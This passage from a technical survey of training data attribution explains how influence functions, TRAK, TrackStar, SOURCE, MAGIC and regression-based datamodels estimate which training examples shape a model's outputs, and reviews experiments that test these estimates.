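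For the network that stopped at an output of 0.25, we can replace the training outcome of 1 with 0.25 and add the example with an outcome of 2, weighted by ε. Ignoring the damping penalty, the best output is then (0.25 + 2ε)/(1 + ε). At ε = 0, this output rises at a rate of 1.75, which matches the Gauss-Newton estimate.

On images of handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues compared the influence estimates with actual changes in test loss. These are the correlations:

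| Network | Retraining from the original starting weights | Continued training without the example | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions per network, the individual correlations with retraining are too noisy to interpret, including the negative ones. The contrast with the last column is much clearer, although for LeNet the rank correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52. Koh and Liang earlier reported a correlation of 0.86 with continued training for a small, unconverged network. They tested the 100 examples with the largest estimated influence, whose effects are probably easier to distinguish from noise than those of random examples.

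Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is often the more useful quantity, because continued training changes a model in ways unrelated to the deleted example. This seems right for a developer looking for mislabeled examples. But a publisher who wants to know whether a model would have behaved differently without its articles is asking about retraining. Grosse and colleagues, who use the PBRF as their standard, expect influence functions to miss cases where training reorganizes a network's internal representations. Bae and colleagues also found that the linearization error rose sharply with the share of examples deleted, so scores for single examples are a weak basis for estimating the effect of removing a large source.

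### Different models from the same data

Training is partly random, so retraining without an example can produce many different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the distribution of models trained with the example to the distribution of models trained without it. The two can differ in more than their averages. In a regression with one feature, deleting one example shifted the average prediction the most. Deleting another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

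Randomness also makes deleting single examples a poor test of influence scores. Suppose a deletion shifts the average output by 0.01, while outputs vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. The shift would be twice its standard error only after about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. Scores could therefore predict the average shifts exactly and still have almost no correlation with the results of individual retraining runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that such tests are noisy, and that low correlations don't prove influence functions wrong. However, more runs would not remove a systematic difference such as the one caused by damping.

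Their main theoretical result is a derivation of influence functions that doesn't assume a convex loss, meaning one shaped like a single bowl. It starts from unrolled differentiation, which follows an actual training run and tracks how the parameters would respond if one example had slightly less weight. Let r be this response. For a mini-batch of B examples with average Hessian H_B, each training step updates it to

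r − ηH_B r + (η/B)∇L(z)

where the last term appears only if z is in the mini-batch. The example's gradient keeps adding to the response, and the curvature keeps shrinking it. *MAGIC* (2025) computes this kind of derivative exactly for a given run, which is more expensive than an influence function.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that if training settles at a local minimum, the response converges to the influence function plus a component in the flat directions. In this influence function, the pseudoinverse of the Hessian replaces the inverse. It inverts the curvature in the curved directions and is zero in the flat ones. For the two-weight network at a = b = 1 and the example with an outcome of 2 for ab, the pseudoinverse gives a rate of 0.5 for each weight.

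Instead of convexity, the theorem requires that the learning rate shrink suitably, that training approach its minimum fast enough, and that the example's gradient have no component in the flat directions. The example with an outcome of 2 for a alone violates the last condition, and its response grows without limit. The response is also expected to diverge if training ends at a saddle point, where the loss curves down in some directions.

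In a test on a network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between unrolled differentiation and influence functions reached about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions had little effect on the predictions. This makes it less surprising that influence functions work in networks. But the result describes the limit of long training, which many large models never approach. It also concerns a small change in an example's weight, so estimating the effect of deleting the example still requires extrapolation.

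### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, so a model with a billion parameters would have one with 10¹⁸ entries. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) estimate that forming such a matrix for p parameters and n examples takes about np² operations, and inverting it takes about p³.

Fortunately, the score requires only the product of the inverse matrix with the test gradient v. The LiSSA algorithm approximates it by starting from r = v and repeatedly computing

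new r = v + r − α(G + λI)r

where α is a small enough step size, and multiplying the final r by α. If there is one parameter with a damped curvature of 0.5, then v = 1 and α = 1 give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on toward 2, which is 1/0.5. Each step costs at least as much as computing a gradient, and an accurate answer can take thousands of steps. The whole procedure has to start again for every new output.

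**Gradient similarity** avoids the problem by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, so the score is the dot product of the test and training gradients. This ignores differences in curvature, which can change the ranking. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second, and the test gradient is (1, 1). Training gradients of (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) score 1 and 0.5, but dividing each component by its curvature changes the scores to 0.01 and 0.5, which reverses their order.

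Koh and Liang found a similar error in a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognize a test image of a 7, but many turned out to be harmful once the Hessian was included. The simpler score misses this because it relies on the dot product of two images, which can't be negative since pixel values are never negative.

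K-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix in a form that is easy to invert. It treats the layers as independent, so each has its own block of the matrix. Within a layer, the gradient for the weights is the product of the layer's inputs and the slopes of the loss at its outputs. The exact block is the average, over the data, of a product of two matrices, one built from the inputs and the other from the slopes. K-FAC averages each matrix separately and then combines the two averages with a Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole other matrix. Inverting the result requires inverting only the two smaller matrices.

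A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its exact block has 10¹² entries, while the two smaller matrices have a million entries each. But averaging inputs and slopes separately is correct only if they are unrelated. Suppose a layer has a single weight and there are two equally common cases. The squared input is 1 in the first case and 9 in the second, and the squared slope is 9 and then 1. Their product is 9 in both cases, so the exact curvature is 9. K-FAC instead multiplies the two averages, 5 and 5, and gets 25.

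**EK-FAC** corrects part of this error. It keeps the directions that K-FAC identifies but uses the actual gradients to measure the curvature along each one, which would give 9 in the example. Grosse and colleagues used it for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In tests on small networks and on a model with 810 million parameters, it matched the PBRF better than gradient similarity did and about as well as LiSSA, with much less computation than LiSSA. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found no clear improvement from the correction in its experiments and used plain K-FAC.

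EK-FAC still ignores interactions between layers, and Grosse and colleagues applied it only to the feed-forward layers, treating the attention layers as fixed. They also set the damping term λ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer. The method divides by the curvature plus λ, so in a direction with a hundredth of the average curvature, λ makes up ten elevenths of the divisor. Scores that depend on such directions therefore mostly reflect the damping.

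Even if computing the inverse takes little compute, finding influential documents still requires the gradient of every training document. Grosse and colleagues estimate that computing these gradients would take about as much compute as pretraining the model, and without further savings it would have to be repeated for every question. They therefore compressed the gradients of many questions and compared all of them with each training gradient in one pass. An alternative was to examine only the 10,000 documents that shared the most distinctive words with the question. This takes less compute, but it excludes documents that influence the answer without sharing the question's vocabulary.

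**TRAK**, by Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turns a network back into a regression. It replaces the output with a straight-line approximation around the trained parameters:

f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z; θ*)′(θ − θ*)

This is a linear model in which the gradient ∇f takes the place of the features. For a classifier, training becomes a logistic regression, and statisticians have had a good approximate deletion formula for that since 1981. A regression with billions of features is still too large, so TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to obtain a much shorter list of numbers, φ. Such random projections approximately preserve the dot products between gradients. The score of training example i for a test case z is

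φ(z)′(Φ′Φ)⁻¹φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

where the rows of Φ are the projected training gradients and pᵢ is the predicted probability of the correct class for example i. Examples that the model already classifies with confidence therefore get scores near zero.

Training runs differ, so TRAK averages these quantities over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data. It then shrinks all scores toward zero and sets the smallest to exactly zero, on the assumption that only a few examples matter for each prediction.

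TRAK's main limitation is its linear approximation. For the two-weight network at a = b = 1, it replaces ab with a + b − 1. At (2, 0.5), an equally good solution, this gives 1.5 instead of the true output of 1. TRAK also omits the division by one minus the leverage, and the same omission made first-order estimates too small in regressions. Park and colleagues found that omitting this made little difference in their experiments, but it could matter for unusual examples with high leverage. Training several models, as TRAK does, is also impractical for the largest language models.

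**TrackStar**, from Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, needs only one trained model. It processes the gradient of each document, and of each question with its answer, as follows:

1. Divide each entry by its typical size, which the training software has already estimated. This keeps a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating the score.
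2. Project the result at random to 65,536 numbers.
3. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R is a matrix that records which gradient patterns are common. This reduces the weight of those patterns.
4. Scale the result to length 1.

The score is the dot product of the two processed gradients. Chang and colleagues estimate R mostly from the questions and only partly from the training documents. Without this weighting, the top results tended to be documents whose wording resembled the question template, such as "is located in the following country", regardless of which place the question was about. Scaling the gradients to length 1 prevents a small number of documents with huge gradients from ranking near the top for many unrelated questions.

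TrackStar's processed training gradients can be stored and reused for later questions, which takes about 24 trillion numbers for a corpus of 365 million documents. TrackStar's corrections improve the search for relevant documents, but they take the score further from the effect of deleting a document. The scaling discards the size of each document's gradient, even though a document with a large gradient may have changed the model more than others. The scores also depend on the other questions used to estimate R, although those questions have no bearing on what would happen if a document were deleted. TrackStar can therefore rank documents for a question, but adding up its scores would not estimate how much the answer would change without a whole website.

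## Experiments that check training data attribution

Influence functions, TRAK and TrackStar all estimate the effect of retraining with something easier to compute, and only experiments can show how much accuracy they lose. In some experiments, researchers delete data, retrain the model and compare the result with the prediction. In others, they withhold a chosen fact or grammatical construction, so that they know which documents a good method should identify.

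### The linear datamodeling score

The simplest check is to delete an example, retrain the model, and compare the resulting change with the example's attribution score. Because training is random, this takes many runs. *LoRIF* (2026) tested 50 deletions from the training data of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on all 1,024 text sequences and 50 models that each lacked one sequence, for a total of 2,550 runs.

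Deleting many examples at once produces larger changes. The standard test of this kind is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK. For one test case it works as follows:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data that each leave out, say, 1% of the examples.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output f for the test case.
3. Predict each output from the scores of the omitted examples: predicted f = f(all data) + Σ scoreᵢ.
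4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual outputs. It is 1 if both put the subsets in the same order and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

The average over many test cases is the method's LDS. When training is random, each subset needs several runs to average out the noise. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained 5 to 100 models on each of 100 subsets.

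Step 3 assumes that the effects of single examples add up. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source library for data attribution, makes the same assumption, because accounting exactly for every combination of examples would require twice as many training runs for each example added.

A high LDS doesn't guarantee that the scores have the right size. In the earlier regression with rows at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the first-order estimates of the slope after each deletion are 0.22, 0.27, 0.29, 0.28 and 0.34. The true slopes are 0.19, 0.27, 0.29, 0.28 and 1.00. Both lists rank the deletions in the same order, so the LDS for single deletions is a perfect 1, even though the last estimate is far too small.

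The LDS is also insensitive to errors about the most influential examples. Suppose deleting one particular example out of 10,000 lowers an output by 1, while deleting any other is equally likely to raise or lower it by 0.1. If each subset leaves out 100 random examples, that example is missing from only 1% of the subsets. A method that gave it a score of zero and scored all the others correctly would still have an LDS above 0.99.

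Another test deletes the training examples with the highest scores. For each of 100 test cases that a classifier got right, Bae and colleagues deleted the top-scoring examples and checked whether retrained models got the case wrong. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) rejects the LDS and uses a similar test for image generators. It deletes the most influential 2% of the training data for each of 20 generated images, which can remove up to 40% of the data in total, then retrains from scratch to see whether the model can still produce those images. Losing that much data could harm almost any image, so the result means little without a comparison to random deletions.

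### SOURCE

Unrolled differentiation, which tracks an example's effect through the whole training run, doesn't assume that training has finished or that there is a single best solution. But an exact calculation requires the parameters from every step. As far as Bae and colleagues knew in 2024, the largest network anyone had applied it to had 300,000 parameters.

Their approximation, SOURCE (an acronym that has nothing to do with data sources), needs only a few saved copies of the model, six in their experiments. It divides the run into segments and treats the average gradients and curvature as constant within each. In a direction with curvature σ, a segment of K steps with learning rate η multiplies the example's gradient by

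(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

Suppose ηK is 10. For a curvature σ of 1, the factor is 1.00, the same as the 1/σ of an ordinary influence function. For a curvature of 0.001, the factor is 9.95, whereas an influence function without damping would give 1,000. The parameters can't move that far along a nearly flat direction in the available steps.

This also gives a reason for damping. An influence function with a damping term λ multiplies the gradient by 1/(σ + λ). With λ = 1/(ηK) = 0.1, the two factors are 0.91 and 9.9, close to those of SOURCE. Damping therefore has roughly the same effect as limiting the length of the training run, and that length determines how much damping to use.

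SOURCE can also handle training that happens in stages, such as pretraining on web text followed by fine-tuning on conversations. During a later stage, the effect of an earlier document in each direction is multiplied by e^(−ηKσ), where σ is the curvature of the later stage's loss in that direction. If ηK is again 10, the effect almost vanishes where the curvature is 1, but about 90% of it remains where the curvature is 0.01. An ordinary influence function can't capture this difference, because it assumes that the final parameters are optimal for the data from both stages.

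Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on networks with 560,000 to 120 million parameters. SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods, especially when training was unfinished or had several stages. When it uses six saved copies of the network, it takes about six times as much computation as an influence function.

### MAGIC

*MAGIC* computes the derivative through training exactly. The first step is to remove all randomness by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data. Otherwise the error of any prediction has two parts:

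average squared error = (prediction − average output)² + variance of the output between runs

Better attribution can reduce only the first part. Without randomness, the second part is zero, so perfect prediction is possible in principle. Removing randomness also changes what is estimated. Earlier methods estimate how newly trained models would behave on average without an example, whereas MAGIC estimates how one particular model would have turned out if the same training run had left that example out. Averaging MAGIC's scores over several seeds would also estimate the average behavior.

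The calculation starts from the gradient of the output at the final parameters and works back through the run. At each step it adds up the contributions of the examples in the mini-batch. Storing the state of the model at every step would take too much memory, so MAGIC uses REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). REPLAY saves only some of the states and repeats parts of the run to recover the rest. This works because a run without randomness always passes through the same states. When REPLAY repeatedly splits a 1,000-step run into tenths, it holds about 30 states at a time and computes about four times as many training steps as the original run.

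Even an exact derivative is useless if the output changes erratically with the weights of the examples. When training is smooth, if 1% more weight on an example raises an output by 0.01, then 2% more should raise it by about 0.02. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training routines are often not smooth in this sense, and that many of the derivatives they calculated were infinite. To test a routine, they train one model on the original data, one with a small change to the data, and one with twice that change. They then check whether the parameters move in the same direction from the first model to the second as from the second to the third. For an image classifier, wider layers and smaller final outputs made training smoother, as did placing the normalization layers before the nonlinear functions instead of after them. These changes lowered accuracy only slightly.

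A developer may have to change the training routine before using MAGIC. One workaround is to treat the parameters after the first few hundred steps as the starting point, but then the data used in those steps get no scores. MAGIC also can't be used on a finished model unless someone can repeat its training run exactly.

Where these conditions hold, MAGIC is much more accurate than earlier methods. One test used ResNet-9, a small image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training images in ten classes. After random deletions of 1% of the images, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the earlier methods, TRAK and EK-FAC. A second test used Gemma-2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on instructions with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. MAGIC reached 0.97, while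 the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the effects correctly, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC were wrong by orders of magnitude.

The comparison probably favors MAGIC somewhat, because the earlier methods are designed to predict the average over many runs, and this test concerned a single run. MAGIC is still a first-order estimate, and its LDS fell as the deleted share rose from 1% to 20%. The Gemma test covers only the fine-tuning data, so it gives no evidence about the far larger amount of text Google used to pretrain the model.

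### Sharing the cost between queries

MAGIC makes a separate pass back through training for every query, or output that someone wants to explain, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of queries. Each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a single query on CIFAR-10, MAGIC takes about 15 minutes on one data-center GPU. TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times longer, but their computation barely increases with more queries.

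In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) estimate scores for many queries from a shared pass. Differentiation is linear, so a pass for the sum of two outputs gives the sum of their scores. Suppose two queries have scores of (2, 0) and (4, 0) for two training examples. A pass for their sum returns (6, 0). A second calculation, which runs forward through training, gives the first query's share as one third and the second's as two thirds. Multiplying the sum by these shares recovers both sets of scores exactly. If the scores were (1, 0) and (0, 1), however, the pass would return (1, 1), and the estimate for both queries would be (0.5, 0.5). The estimates are therefore accurate only to the extent that the queries depend on the training data in similar ways.

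Their two methods, MAGE and SPELL, choose the combinations of queries differently. MAGE tries to minimize the total squared error of all the scores, which favors queries with large scores. SPELL gives every query about the same weight, as the LDS does. Chen and colleagues tested both on 500 queries, using ResNet-9 and a fine-tuned language model with 92 million parameters. These are the LDS values after random deletions of 1% of the data:

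| Method | Passes | ResNet-9 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Random combinations | 50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Random combinations | 100 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

MAGE did slightly worse than random combinations, even though it came much closer to the true scores overall. With 100 passes on ResNet-9, its relative error was 0.16, compared with 0.78 for SPELL. This happened because the size of the scores varies greatly between queries. In a set of 1,000 image queries, the quarter with the largest scores accounted for 99% of the sum of squared scores. MAGE estimated the scores of these queries almost perfectly but gave little information about many of the others.

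MAGE may suit a user who cares about total value, such as the price of each example across all queries, while SPELL is the better choice for explaining individual outputs. But using fewer passes greatly reduces accuracy. With a tenth of the passes, SPELL achieves less than 40% of MAGIC's LDS. Even without the forward calculations, 50 passes still take as much computation as 150 to 250 training runs.

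### Errors in methods that follow the training run

Most methods that follow the training run assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train modern networks with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to compute that parameter's steps, so removing an example also changes later steps through these averages.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a formula that takes AdamW into account and compared it with the usual one. They removed an example from a single training step, continued the run and measured how the loss on a test case changed. These are some of the rank correlations between predicted and actual changes:

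| Network and data | Learning rate | Usual formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

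The AdamW formula was better in every setting but still poor at high learning rates. Most of the remaining error came from the first-order estimate. Each step adds a small error that grows with the learning rate, and these errors accumulate until the end of the run, so examples from early in training are the hardest to score. Deng and colleagues also found a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. The estimates had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors, so users could use them to identify which scores to distrust.

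MAGIC avoids the first problem because it differentiates the optimizer the developer used. The second problem applies to MAGIC in principle, which is probably part of why it needs smooth training. The correlations in the table aren't directly comparable with MAGIC's, because removing one example from one step changes the model far less than removing 1% of the data throughout training.

### Withholding grammar and facts

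A good LDS means that a method predicts numbers well, but many users want attribution to show them the documents from which a model learned a particular thing. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this with GPT-2-type language models, which they trained from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

In one experiment, researchers chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and removed every sentence that contained it from the training text. They then trained one model on the full text and another on the filtered text. If only the full-text model preferred correct sentences to incorrect ones, it had presumably learned the property from the removed sentences. The researchers computed influence scores for the full-text model using K-FAC, TrackStar and simple gradient similarity. To isolate the property, they ranked each training sentence by its influence on a correct sentence minus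 its influence on an incorrect counterpart, then counted how many of the top ten had the property.

The study covered four constructions:

- **Quantifiers after "there":** "There are few cars" is correct, and "There are all cars" is not.
- **Reflexives:** "The boy hurt himself", not "herself".
- **Word order in questions:** "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"
- **Words that need a negation:** "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".

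With 5.6 billion tokens, filtering reduced accuracy on words that need a negation from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It also reduced accuracy on reflexives and questions to chance or below. The filtered model still did better than chance on the "there" construction, because the construction was easy to learn and the filter probably missed some instances.

Facts were harder to withhold. The researchers removed sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and most sentences that mentioned just one of them, unless that name was very common. For a model trained on Wikipedia, this lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3% on facts with enough support in the text. The model trained on the filtered text also got some facts right that the model trained on the full text got wrong. Removing Warsaw, for example, could lead the model to correctly name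 Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. The researchers therefore evaluated the scores only on facts that the model trained on the full text got right and the other got wrong, which left 261 facts from Wikipedia and 52 from a larger mix of public texts.

The share of top-ten sentences with the right property reached 86% for "there", 51% for questions and for words that need a negation, and 30% for reflexives. For facts, it reached 35% with the mixed texts and 26% with Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on all four constructions, and TrackStar did best on facts. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

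The researchers also tried BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It scored 100% in the top ten on reflexives and matched the best influence method on questions. Reflexives were easy for it because "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ in one word, so subtracting one score from the other leaves a search for that word, and any sentence with "himself" contains a reflexive. The subtraction hurt its results on facts, because "Paris is in France" minus "Paris is in Germany" leaves a search for France alone, which finds many sentences that don't mention Paris. BM25 did much better when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence only.

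Most of the other retrieved sentences were related to the property. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could offer partial support, because it also links the boy to a masculine word. For words that need a negation, some sentences contained only the negation or only the word. For facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned just one part of the fact, and 19% mentioned both. About a fifth were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

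These sentences may still have influenced the answer. The filtered model's failure proves that the withheld sentences mattered as a group, but it doesn't rule out contributions from other text. For example, a model trained on text that often mentions Paris will tend to answer "Paris", which can help it get a question about France right. However, the study used one random seed per model and didn't test the effect of deleting the retrieved sentences, so it can't show how many of them influenced the output.

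### Why the text that states a fact can rank low

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used invented facts to test attribution methods in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value. The model could not have learned these values in its earlier training, so when it gives a function's value, a good method should rank the documents about that function above all others.

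When each of 50 facts appeared in only one document, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. When each appeared in 50 differently worded documents, TRAK's top 50 contained fewer than 10% of the right ones. EK-FAC dropped from 70% to 45%. SOURCE stayed below 35% throughout, even though it takes the course of training into account. The researchers then added distractors, which had the same format as the question but were about an unrelated function, and TRAK found almost none of the right documents. BM25 did well in all of these tests because the functions had distinctive names.

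When several documents state the same fact, each can correctly receive a low score because the others mask the effect of removing it, as with duplicate rows in a regression. For example, suppose a model gives the right answer with probability c/(c + 1) after training on c documents that state it. Deleting the only such document lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0, but deleting one of 50 lowers it from 0.9804 to 0.9800. A document that only teaches the model the question's format could easily have a larger effect than one of those 50, and a perfect method would then rank it higher.

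Part of the problem, however, lies in how the methods are computed. The loss for a token is usually −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to it. Yu and colleagues compare this with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). The two gradients are related by

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

If the model predicts the crucial token in a training document with 99% confidence, the usual gradient is only a hundredth of the other gradient. The token that states the fact then contributes almost nothing to the document's score, while less predictable words around it contribute a lot. Averaging over the whole document reduces that token's contribution further.

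With distractors and 50 documents per fact, gradient similarity recovered 1% of the right documents. Using the log-odds raised this to 35%, counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 30%, and doing both raised it to 100%. On a separate set of real facts, the log-odds also improved predictions of how deleting data and retraining would change the model, by a factor of up to 4.9, so it corrected errors about influence and didn't just make the results look more plausible.

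Even if influence were estimated perfectly, it would differ from what a reader means by a source. A reader wants a text that states the answer, and finding one is what Cohen-Wang and colleagues call corroborative attribution. BM25 is good at finding such texts, but it doesn't use the model, so it would return the same document even if the developer had left that document out of training. A deletion score can correctly assign most of the influence to texts that don't state the answer.

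### Agreement between methods

If all methods measured the same thing well, they would produce similar rankings. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. Some methods, including influence functions, used gradients. The rest used the model's internal states, text comparisons by a separate model, or shared words.

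Rankings of the training data agreed moderately between methods that used the same kind of information, but little between methods that used different kinds, where the amount of agreement depended on the task. This pattern held across models of different sizes and families, so it probably isn't specific to one network.

Schoenegger and Roth also took random pairs of training documents and tested whether one method's scores predicted which of the two another method ranked higher. They suggest that agreement on such pairs may explain why very different methods have performed similarly in practical tasks like selecting training data. For those tasks, a method that takes little compute may be good enough even if its full ranking differs considerably from those of other methods.

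They interpret the low agreement as a sign that the methods capture different kinds of influence. That may be true, but similarity between texts is not a measure of causal influence unless an experiment shows that it predicts that influence. Comparing methods with each other can't establish which is right, and two methods with the same flaw would agree. Someone who wants to blame or pay the supplier of a document may get a different result depending on the method they choose.

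### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

Attribution would be most useful if developers could act on it, for example by deleting the examples that cause an unwanted behavior. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on the tendency to decline questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. They used EK-FAC to score the fine-tuning examples of four language models with one to seven billion parameters, then selected the 2.5% of examples that should most encourage declining ("helpful") and the 2.5% that should most discourage it ("harmful").

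If the scores are right, deleting the harmful examples or doubling the weight of the helpful ones should make a model decline more often. Neither did so reliably. The effects were unstable during training, sometimes went in the wrong direction, and were no better than those from changing randomly chosen examples. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

The researchers then kept the questions in the selected examples and replaced the answers with ones that decline. This worked much better. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined:

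| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting selected examples had a larger effect than rewriting random ones in every model, so the scores did contain useful information. The selected examples seem to be questions where declining is a plausible response. In one helpful example, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response is to decline. In one harmful example, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response is a confident comparison. Rewriting that response reverses what a model learns from the example, whereas deleting the example only removes one among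 many.

Luo and colleagues found the same contrast when they studied refusals of dangerous requests in OLMo2-7B. The model scored 0.84 on HarmBench, a test of such refusals. Deleting the helpful examples lowered the score to 0.83, and deleting random ones lowered it to 0.81, although the helpful ones should have mattered more. Rewriting the helpful examples to comply lowered it to 0.42, compared with 0.63 for random ones. Rewriting them to refuse had the side effect of lowering the model's score on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 0.52 to 0.25.

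The failure of deletion in Luo and colleagues' experiment is consistent with MAGIC's success at predicting the effects of deletion. Luo and colleagues used an approximate influence function, and they measured whether the model declined, while their scores estimated the probability of particular answers. They also deleted examples chosen for their high scores, which often resemble each other. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that choosing examples by their individual scores ignores interactions between them. MAGIC's published tests used random deletions, so they don't show whether it would predict the effect of deleting a group selected this way.

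## Experiments that vary the sources and fit a regression

Influence can also be measured by running a model many times on different data and fitting a regression to the results. This requires no gradients or Hessian, and the procedure is the same for training images, whole websites and passages in a prompt:

1. Choose at random which inputs to include, or how much of each.
2. Train or run the model on them and record an output.
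3. After many repetitions, fit a regression that predicts the output from the choice of inputs.
4. Read each coefficient as the influence of its input.

If sᵢ is 1 when input i is present and 0 when it is absent, the surrogate regression is

predicted output = w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_d s_d

LIME and Kernel SHAP fit similar regressions on the features of a single case. Unlike the coefficients in the Coleman Report, theirs have a causal meaning because the experimenter assigns the inputs at random.

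### One indicator per training example

Ilyas, Park and colleagues applied this method to image classifiers in *Datamodels* (2022). To explain the output for one test image, they gave each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 its own indicator. They trained 300,000 small networks, each on a random half of the images, and reused these networks for every test image. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one data-center GPU, so a machine with eight GPUs could train them all in about a week. The output they recorded was the margin, the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong class.

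With 50,000 coefficients and partly random training, ordinary least squares would fit a lot of noise. Ilyas and colleagues therefore used LASSO, which minimizes

average squared error + λ × Σ|wᵢ|

The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Without it, a regression on all 300,000 networks predicted new runs less accurately than a penalized regression on only 10,000.

For new random halves of the data, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins, which were averaged over 100 networks per subset. Part of this correlation reflects differences between test images, because an easy image has a high margin whatever the training data. But predicted and actual margins were also correlated across subsets for individual images. In a harder test, the researchers removed 10 to 1,280 training images that seemed especially similar or influential, rather than random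 ones. The predicted and actual effects still had a correlation of 0.96.

Ilyas and colleagues also used the coefficients to show that many predictions are fragile. For about half of 300 test images, removing at most 250 training images chosen using the coefficients was enough to make networks misclassify the test image on average. For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 was enough. When they chose the training images with other attribution methods, they had to remove more than 600 to achieve the same for a fifth of the test images.

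*DsDm* (2024) points out that this kind of regression finds the best linear coefficients with enough runs, but that collecting the runs takes a lot of compute. TRAK needs far fewer models because it uses gradients.

### From examples to domains

To reduce computation, developers of language models group the training text into domains, such as code or news, so the regression has tens or hundreds of coefficients instead of billions. They also run the experiment on much smaller models, called proxy models. The goal is usually to find the best proportion of each domain in the large model's training text, a task known as data mixing.

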